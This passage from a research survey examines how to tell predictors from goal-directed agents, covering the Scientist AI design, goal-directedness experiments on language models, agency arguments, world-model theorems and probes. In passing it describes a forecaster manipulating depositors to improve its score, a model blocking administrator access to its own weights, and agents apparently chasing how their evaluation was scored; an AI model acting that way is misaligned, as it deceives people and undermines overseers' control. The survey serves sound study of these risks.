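The proposals so far accept a predictor that pursues a high score and try to make honest predictions score best. Scientist AI is meant to be a predictor with no preference about the outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines agency in terms of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world), and the design is supposed to have only intelligence. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the three as a matter of degree and bases the design on separating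 understanding from preference.

Bengio and colleagues worked out the argument in 2026. Their pipeline first rewrites the training data, so that a newspaper's sentence "the bank is sound" becomes "the chief executive said in May that the bank is sound". Whether the bank *is* sound becomes a hidden fact for the predictor to estimate. Human goals and lies then appear in the data as things to explain rather than text to imitate. Training moves the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for this fixed dataset. The loss and the updates, like the choice among saved versions, must not depend on the predictor's results after release.

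The design treats publication as an intervention. For each candidate forecast $q$, ordinary program code asks the predictor how likely the event would be if the system announced $q$. The code then looks for a value that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate and $\tilde{Q}$ is the published answer. This is the self-consistency condition again. In the two-influence example the code would find 50% both times.

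In the bank-run example it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and something has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding code, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. A sensible criterion would pick 10% because it does the least harm. Choosing a prediction for its consequences makes the complete system partly instrumental, even if the predictor is purely epistemic. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that the overall system may be agentic. The advantage of putting the rule in code is that anyone can read it, whereas a preference inside a trained network has to be found first.

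The rule still needs careful wording. When no forecast is self-consistent, the proposal is to publish one that comes close. Suppose the government will certainly rescue the bank if the forecast chance of failure is 50% or more, and otherwise the bank has an 80% chance of failing. No forecast is self-consistent in this case. The closest whole percentage is 49%, which is off by 31 points because the bank gets no rescue. A forecast of 50% would save the bank but be off by 50 points. A separate safety check blocks answers that would cause more harm than silence, but it would allow the 49% forecast, because the bank also has an 80% chance of failing if no forecast is published.

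The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of loss and training multiplies this by at most a thousand, the bound is one in a million. The safety case depends on both numbers being small, which the paper supports with informal arguments, not measurements. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, calls the framework a fundamental shift. However, the paper gives only a list of requirements for rewriting the data, not a finished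 algorithm.

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on nothing selecting predictors for their effects. The rules forbid such selection within a training run. Between runs, the developer may add observed consequences to the next dataset, which amounts to repeated refitting and should lead to self-consistent forecasts. But if investors or customers favour whichever laboratory's forecasts turned out best, they select predictors across runs, like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and rules about a single run don't prevent this.

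The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small assumes that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which a random predictor would hardly ever make. But one published forecast may be enough to cause a bank run. If that forecast puts the chance of a run at 90% and the run follows, the predictor has not made an error.

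## Experiments that measure goal-directedness in language models

No published study appears to have run the causal discovery algorithms, the Bayesian agent-or-device test or MEG on a language model. Xu and Rivera adapted the Bayesian comparison for their classifiers, and Ward and colleagues based a test on the causal idea of adaptation and tried it on GPT-4. The most extensive experiment on language models instead compares what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow.

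### Effort compared with ability

A model can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG can give a low score in both cases. To separate them, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test each relevant ability separately, calculate how well a model with those abilities should do on a larger task, and count any shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness:

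$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $R$ is an average result on the task, such as the height of a tower. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average from random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best average that any policy with the model's capabilities could reach. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

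Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. A model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The best tower is 17 centimetres high, and random choices average 15.33. Judging by how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only task, its towers should average 16.8. If they actually average 16.4, the score is

$$\frac{16.4 - 15.33}{16.8 - 15.33} \approx 0.73.$$

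The experiments use a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model writes a command such as "measure a" or "stack a on b", and a program carries it out and returns the result. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt mentions these errors and allows any number of measurements. Averaging repeated measurements makes comparisons more reliable. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 centimetres high, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 34% of the time, but averages of sixteen readings do so about 5% of the time.

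| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, despite occasional random actions and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
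| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

For Information Gathering, the researchers recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate block heights. They then added errors drawn from this record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that now looked tallest. They used the average tower height over 10,000 such simulations as their estimate of what the model could achieve. They ran similar simulations for the other tasks.

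### Results for eight models

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. All eight are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but these often invented the program's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

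Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block in this world can be.

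The scores differed from task performance. No model was perfect at Plan and Execute. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built towers about as well within the larger task as when building was the only task. The two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the larger task, which lowered their scores.

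Models often do worse on long texts, which could also have caused the shortfall. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so text length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

#### Consistency and encouragement

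The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a somewhat task-independent property of a model. They also ran two tests based on studies of human persistence. In one, a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. In the other, they counted how many measurements a model took before it submitted a height. Both tests ranked the models in a similar order, except for the Gemini models in the first and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second.

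This is moderate evidence for a stable trait. The four tasks are far from independent because they share the same blocks and several subtasks, and a ranking of eight models can look stable for many reasons. The number of measurements is also a doubtful sign of persistence, since weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. Everitt and colleagues used the median to limit this problem. They suggest that establishing the trait properly would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

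Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Information Gathering when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Both effects were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained far below the level its abilities allowed. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the same model came close to full goal-directedness on this task, unless averaging over three, four and five blocks hid a larger shortfall with five.

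### What the score leaves out

A model that is equally careless in every task gets a perfect score. In the three-block example, suppose another model takes only one reading per block even when estimating heights is its whole task. The simulations then predict towers of 16.4 centimetres, which is the height it actually builds, so its score is 1. The model that was careful when only estimating heights but careless in the larger task built equally good towers and scored 0.73.

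Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. The general drop in measurements supports this assumption, but the less goal-directed models also tended to take fewer measurements when estimating heights was their only task. These models' measured abilities therefore probably reflect some lack of effort, so the scores may understate how much models differ in goal-directedness.

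The result also depends on how the researcher describes the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* contrasts wanting to win a tennis match with wanting to win it in under a certain number of minutes. Similarly, a model that aims to build a tall tower in few steps may pursue that goal perfectly and still score lower because it takes too few measurements. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly.

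The formula can be applied to forecasters, although the study did not include any. Suppose the newspaper prints the bank forecast and the chance of failure is $0.2 + 0.6p$, the strong influence from the earlier example. If the result is the forecaster's realised score, the best forecasts are 0% and 100%, with a loss of 0.20. Choosing at random among steps of ten percentage points gives an average loss of 0.23. An honest forecaster that could work out the effect of its answers but always announces the self-consistent 50% has a loss of 0.25, so its goal-directedness is

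$$\frac{-0.25 + 0.23}{-0.20 + 0.23} \approx -0.67.$$

A forecaster that manipulates depositors to improve its score gets 1. But if the result is how close the forecast comes to the bank's actual chance of failure, the honest forecaster gets 1. The measure can distinguish the two forecasters only when the researcher knows which goal to test. For a sealed forecaster and the goal of making the bank fail, every policy has the same result, so the formula gives 0/0, while MEG gives zero.

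The block experiments test a small deployed loop of a further-trained network, its prompt and the program that runs the blocks. Because the prompt always sets the goal, the experiments measure how fully the loop pursues a given goal and can't show whether the network has any goal of its own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives an example of a worrying goal, in which a language model tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Testing whether a model has that goal would require a prompt that doesn't supply it.

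### A maze with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on a task in which the best move is always known. The model received a whole grid as text and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. The researchers varied the grid's size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and its walls from none to a full maze, and counted how many moves lay on a shortest path.

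The share of best moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model responds to the layout of the task and doesn't just favour certain directions. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because the study doesn't use Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability. Arghal and colleagues note that a wrong move may be a sensible choice if the model has misread the grid, so they also examined the network's internal activity.

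They then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key. This figure means little without a baseline, since a random wrong move will often bring the model closer to the key.

In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, whereas a model indifferent to the key would pick it up about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With roughly 100 runs of each kind, that four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

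Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. If so, the detour could be ordinary text prediction, because characters in games usually take the keys they see. It could also come from a weak goal of collecting keys, and the runs don't distinguish these explanations. As in the block tasks, the system being tested is a network in a loop with a prompt that states the goal. The useless key still improves on those tasks, because it gives the model an opportunity to pursue something the prompt didn't ask for.

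### Testing GPT-4 for intentions

Ward and colleagues' 2024 experiments on GPT-4 are now mostly of historical interest, but they remain the closest application of the causal approach to a language model. Ward and colleagues illustrate their idea of guaranteeing an outcome with an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

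In simplified form, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is another available policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

and this is not true for any smaller set of outcomes. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the other policy if $Y$ still turned out as it would under $\pi$. The full definition also lets the researcher fix outcomes only in some of the possible circumstances. The behavioural version, which they used on GPT-4, leaves out utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that always responds optimally and changes its policy only to gain utility.

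Applied to the printed bank forecasts, which Ward and colleagues don't discuss, the definition distinguishes a forecaster that maximises its score from an honest one. Under the strong influence, the score-maximiser might announce 100%, which makes the chance of failure 80% and the loss 0.20. If the same failures would happen whatever it announced, announcing 80% would cut the loss to 0.16. It would change its answer, so it intended at least some of the failures its forecast caused. An honest forecaster announces 50%, and the bank then fails half the time. If those outcomes were fixed, 50% would still be the best answer, so the honest forecaster would have no reason to change it and intended none of the failures.

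An outcome is harder to guarantee in a conversation than in an equation, as the examples about aspirin and explosives showed. In Ward and colleagues' clearest demonstration, a game, the system prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 kept steering towards bananas. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

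Ward and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had mentioned a monkey, it moved on to bananas. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the intermediate step too.

The apple control shows that GPT-4 didn't simply stop whenever the user named a fruit. However, Ward and colleagues give only one conversation for each case, so readers can't tell how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way. The prompt also supplied the goal and the intermediate step. A system that only predicts text would probably write much the same replies, since they are what a character with that goal would say. The agent that passes the test may therefore be the character in the conversation, and the network need not have the same goal.

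### Base models and further-trained models

Researchers could study where goal-directedness comes from by running the same test on a base model and on a version of it that developers have trained further on instructions or rewards. No published experiment appears to have done this with any measure of goal-directedness. The experiments above all used further-trained models.

The available comparisons are illustrative examples. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows how two versions of Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, respond to the same instruction. The base version continues the instruction as text, while the further-trained version answers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names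 George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and an entry dated 1 September. A further-trained model would answer the implied question and stop.

These examples show that further training makes a model treat a request as something to carry out. They don't show that the base model is less able to pursue a goal. If the prompt were the first half of a transcript in which a careful builder measures every block ten times, a base model might well continue with more careful measuring. A fair experiment would give both versions the same transcripts, including some by careless builders. If the base model's effort varied with the builder's care while the further-trained model's effort stayed the same, that would suggest that further training had made a tendency stable in the network.

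*AgentHabit* (2026) compared prompt instructions with training on records of another model's work as ways to change how Google's Gemma 4 models carry out everyday tasks. The results suggest that training on such records may not be enough by itself to produce the intended changes. The study measured work habits, not goal-directedness, but the finding gives reason not to assume that a model adopts whatever goals its training examples display.

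Evidence from outside such small test worlds is less controlled. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents in a July incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored. This judgement is about the deployed system as a whole and doesn't settle whether the motive came from the weights, the instructions or the agents' messages to one another.

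### Arguments that language models are not agents

Some philosophers argue that a language model isn't an agent however well it pursues the goals in its prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, rely on embodied theories of mind, which explain thinking through a body's activity in its surroundings. On their account, a system must meet three conditions to be an autonomous agent:

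1. *Individuality*: it produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its environment.
2. *Normativity*: what is good or bad for it follows from what it needs to keep going.
3. *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with the environment and regulates them according to its own norms.

"Transforming Agency" (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that an agent must produce and maintain itself, generate its own goals or norms, and be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it swims to where there is more. The paper argues that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. The model's activity did not produce it and doesn't directly affect it, because processing text doesn't change its weights.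 It also doesn't generate its own goals. The paper compares GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. It calls ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having a purpose itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that their verdict depends on which theory of the mind one accepts. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they find it difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. Their own conditions don't strictly require a living body, since they think a self-sustaining network of habits can also be a basis for agency.

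Their normativity condition requires that a system have a goal that doesn't come from someone else, which the block and banana experiments don't test. But this condition doesn't separate epistemic systems from instrumental ones. A forecaster trained by reinforcement learning to start bank runs would fail it because the developer chose the score. The forecaster would still start bank runs, even though it would not be an autonomous agent in their sense.

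In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) criticize the deployed loop. They argue that we must be able to say which thing the agent is before we can attribute goals or plans to it. This requires four conditions. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents (*identifiability*). It must remain the same agent during a run (*continuity*) and from one run to the next (*persistence*). Its descriptions, aims and actions must not contradict one another (*consistency*).

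They trace the difficulty to four features of the underlying network: it stores nothing between calls, its outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can alter those outputs greatly, and it receives all its input as text. They think adding a memory doesn't solve this, because it only adds text to the prompt. Tools leave clearer records, but the same network still controls when they are used. If a newspaper ran two copies of its bank forecaster with partly shared notes, it would be unclear whether the newspaper had one forecaster or two.

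Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies also change. They reply that a person persists regardless of how anyone describes them, and that the law gives a company a continuing identity, while a language model agent has nothing comparable. They also consider the objection that only performance matters, and reply that instability can be harmful in complex, high-stakes work, though they concede that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question.

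The claim that these systems struggle to meet any criterion of agency is too strong. Randomness alone doesn't rule out a goal, since a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time still has a positive MEG score. The stable order of models in the block tasks and the unchanged results on rotated grids are also evidence against extreme instability, though neither experiment included systematic rewording of the instructions.

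*AgentHabit* tested the effect of instructions by telling two sizes of Gemma 4 to adopt their least frequent behaviour on each of 23 scales. On the 22 scales where both models received the same instruction, the changes in one model correlated strongly with those in the other (0.909). Deliberate instructions therefore seem to change behaviour in a fairly regular way within one family of models. Perrier and Bennett are also concerned about small, accidental changes of wording, and propose that developers measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment.

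## World models and the evidence from inside networks

A researcher can't determine from sealed forecasts alone whether a bank forecaster would stay honest once the newspaper printed its answers, but the trained network may provide more evidence. It might contain a plan, a trace of a preferred outcome, or a detailed model of how depositors react.

World models have received the most mathematical attention. Two theorems show that a system that performs well in enough different situations must have learned how its environment works.

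### What a robust forecaster must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that receives some facts and makes one decision, such as a forecast. Someone then changes the environment, and the system is given a description of the change and has to decide well without retraining. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable without reference to any other, such as by fixing a bank's share price. A researcher can also mix interventions by applying each with some probability.

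A system needs to represent causes as well as correlations to cope with such changes. Suppose low share prices and bank failures tend to occur together. Low prices may frighten depositors and so cause failures, or banks that are about to fail may lose value beforehand. Past data can fit both explanations equally well. But if the government starts propping up share prices, a forecaster needs the correct explanation to predict whether banks will fail, because the policy saves banks only if low prices cause failures.

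Richens and Everitt prove that if a system decides optimally after every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable never changes the average score.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. For example, suppose weak banks fail 80% of the time and the bank forecaster answers only "fail" or "survive". A researcher announces that the government will rescue each weak bank with probability $r$. The chance of failure becomes $0.8(1-r)$, so the best answer switches to "survive" at $r = 0.375$. An observer who sees this switch can calculate the original chance of failure as $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$, although the forecaster never stated a probability.

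If the system's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and for small shortfalls the error is proportional to the shortfall. If the forecaster's accuracy can be up to four percentage points below the best possible, the switch can come a little early or late, and the observer's estimate will lie between 77% and 83%. The observer may then miss weak causal links.

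The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and Richens and Everitt give classification and regression as examples. Despite the paper's title, the theorem therefore covers the sealed forecaster and not the mouse in the maze, though they expect it to extend to systems that act. Robust predictors and robust agents therefore both have causal world models, so finding one in a network doesn't show whether the network is a predictor or an agent.

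### What a general agent must know

The later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers systems that receive a goal and then choose one action after another. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the red square and then the blue one, or a choice between sequences. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The system always sees the current state and never acts at random.

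The theorem also assumes some competence. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the system must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible system, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

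$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The researcher extracts the estimate by offering the system a series of either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot mouse on the icy floor follows any instruction and ends up where it aims 75% of the time. It can succeed either by ringing a bell and then staying on course in at most $k$ of its next 20 attempts to go right, or by flashing a light and then staying on course in more than $k$. Its first action shows which result it treats as more likely. At $k = 14$, "more than 14" has a probability of 62%, so it should flash the light. At $k = 15$, "at most 15" has a probability of 59%, so it should ring the bell. The switch shows that the robot stays on course about 15 times in 20.

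The table gives the largest possible error in estimating a transition probability of 0.75.

| Most sub-goals in a goal | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

A system that achieves long goals only a tenth as often as the best possible system must therefore still contain quite a lot of information about its environment. But even a very capable system could in principle contain almost no information about rare events such as bank runs. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, a failure rate of 10% and 101 sub-goals, the permitted error is nearly five times the probability itself.

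A system that only pursues goals for the next step does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such a system chooses perfectly, its choices put no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Roughly, a mouse that has to be on the right after one move should aim right whether this works 60% or 90% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from its choice.

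They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error shrank with longer goals at about the rate in the formula. The method therefore seems to work under weaker assumptions than the theorem's, at least in a tiny environment.

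Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

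The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the state fully, even if all states look the same to it, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals in the proof refer to real states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as any agent could, so it only has to understand which option is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent sees, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

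The either-or goals in effect turn a forecasting question into a task. The robot mouse flashes a light to signal its prediction of whether it will stay on course more than 14 times.

### Why a world model is not enough

An oracle could answer the same question in words and reveal the same probability without entering the maze. A printed table that lists the probability of each next square for every current square and move would be a perfect world model, but it would take no actions. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles, which some researchers propose as a safer alternative to agents, as essentially world models. So a system may contain a world model, as general agents do, without being an agent.

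A world model alone lacks a goal and a way of choosing actions. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision for any score that depends on the model's variables. This makes a world model valuable to an agent, but the model does not determine which goal the agent pursues. The same model of depositors could help a regulator protect the bank or a speculator bring it down.

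The theorems also don't show that a system plans with its world model. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes one. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their assumptions, and anyone could extract the world model from it, but looking up an entry involves no planning.

### Predicting everything or only what matters

World models also differ in what they are trained to predict. Most learn to predict the next state as exactly as possible. The model inside MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns to predict only what its planner uses: rewards, good moves and the value of a position. Its training doesn't require it to reproduce the board or the screen.

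*Value equivalence* describes what such training aims for. Let $v(s')$ be the value of state $s'$, meaning the future reward that the system can expect from there. A model $\hat{P}$ is value equivalent to the true environment $P$ if it gives the right rewards and

$$\sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

for the actions and value functions that matter. Only the average value has to be right.

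Suppose that after an announcement, a bank keeps either 90% or 70% of its deposits, with equal probability, and that a state's value is the share of deposits the bank keeps. A model that always predicts 80% is value equivalent because it gives the correct average value, even though the bank never keeps 80%. Now suppose the bank needs 75% of its deposits to survive, and the value is 1 if it survives and 0 if it fails. The true average value is 0.5, but the model's is 1. Training for good decisions would have to change the model, while training to predict the next state exactly would give "90% or 70%" under either definition of value.

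This suggests that a researcher could separate the two kinds of model by changing the reward while keeping the dynamics the same, retraining, and comparing the original and retrained models' predictions of the next state. Under the causal definition, the reward's mechanism has an edge to the model only if the reward helped shape the model. No published study appears to have used this intervention as a test for agents.

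A positive result would need a further check, because a model that learns to predict rewards will change when the rewards change even if nobody acts on its predictions, much as the click predictor changed when users began to react differently. Repeating the experiment with the planner disconnected from the model would test for this. If the model still changes with the reward, the change comes only from training it to predict one more quantity. This would probably happen with MuZero's model, because its loss measures prediction errors. A world model may then be only a predictor when considered alone, even if it was built entirely to serve an agent.

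#### The reward also chooses the data

The intervention can also give a false positive, because an agent's reward affects where it goes and therefore what data its model learns from. Suppose the cheese is on the right, and the mouse visits the right-hand corridor 980 times and the left-hand one 20 times. A model trained only to predict the next square will typically misjudge the chance of slipping by about 1 percentage point on the right and 10 on the left. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse starts again, the larger error will typically be on the right. The model changes with the reward even though its loss has no term for cheese.

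To avoid this, the researcher can train both versions on the same fixed recordings, ideally made by something that moves at random. A next-state model trained twice in exactly the same way on the same recordings must be identical both times. But this version of the experiment deliberately excludes the reward's influence on the data the agent gathers. That influence matters if the question is whether the model *and its creation process* respond to the reward.

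### Interactive video world models

People now apply the term "world model" to many kinds of systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. In an interactive video model, a user presses a key and the model generates the next frames.

A video world model trained only on recorded video and key presses has no reward in its loss, so the reward-change intervention should not change it. It also doesn't choose actions, since the user supplies them. If a figure in the video runs for the exit, that goal belongs to the character and not to the model, as with the speculator whose memo a language model continues.

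When a planner is attached to the model, it proposes several sequences of actions, the model generates what would follow from each, and the planner scores the results and carries out the best sequence. If somebody changes the reward, this loop acts differently at once, without retraining. The causal definition also requires the loop to stop responding to the reward once its actions have no effect. A frozen model that gets no information about that change will keep generating the old effects, and the planner will keep choosing by them. The loop therefore counts as an agent only if the model gets information about such changes, through recent frames or further training.

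Models that predict actions as well as observations are harder to classify because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes, they blur the boundary between predicting a world and acting in it. Such a model has its own policy, copied from whoever acted in the training recordings, and could steer a robot without a planner. If its developers kept only recordings of successful attempts, a reward has shaped that policy, even though the training loss only measures prediction error.

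### Probes for goals

A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to identify some property from a network's internal activity. Xu and Rivera trained one to tell one-token language models from all-token ones. They report that an accuracy above 70% is possible for the models trained on every token, while guessing between two equally common kinds would give 50%. Repeating the experiment with a different random seed changed little, so the probe was probably detecting something real.

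It may not have detected goal-directedness, though. In the Taxi game, where their classifiers took the policies themselves as input instead of internal activity, Xu and Rivera damaged some trained policies by switching 70 to 80 actions at random. The damaged policies got stuck in loops and pursued no consistent goal. A classifier for goal-directedness should have rated them lower, but theirs did not.

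This fits the main objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A probe learns from examples that its makers chose and labelled, and they hope it will generalise to other systems. Without an exact criterion for having a goal, nobody can check whether the probe has generalised.

Rajcic and Søgaard add two philosophical objections. Two networks may pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow may have nothing inside it that represents cheese.

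They support the argument with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two simple classification tasks. Probes given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This shows that raw weights are hard to interpret, but not that goals leave no trace in a network. Xu and Rivera's probe read activity, which is usually easier to interpret. The two "goals" were also just ways of sorting data points, and running the networks on a few examples would probably have been enough to tell them apart.

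Arghal and colleagues used probes for a narrower purpose, to find out what their grid-walking model represented about its task. They could decode the model's position, the goal's location and sequences of several planned moves from its internal activity. Before the model reasoned in text, this activity carried broader spatial information and longer plans, but afterwards it mainly carried information about the next move. However, the prompt contained the map and named the goal, so a model asked only to describe the grid might well represent the goal's location too. Running the same probes on that task would be a useful control.

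### Plans inside language models

The best-studied case of planning in a language model is the rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model should write a second line that rhymes. It could *improvise*, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could *plan*, choosing "rabbit" in advance and writing a line that ends with it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a causal criterion for distinguishing the two. A model plans if it represents a future word at an earlier position and this representation influences the words in between.

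Researchers at Anthropic reported planning of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the internal features for the planned word and injected an alternative, the model ended the line differently. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the strongest part of this evidence is that the intervention worked only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. The paper also notes that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the result end to end, because both the model and the tool for reading its features were proprietary.

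Results from open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best-controlled study, Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026), is narrower. It compares what a probe can read with what the model uses, in models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

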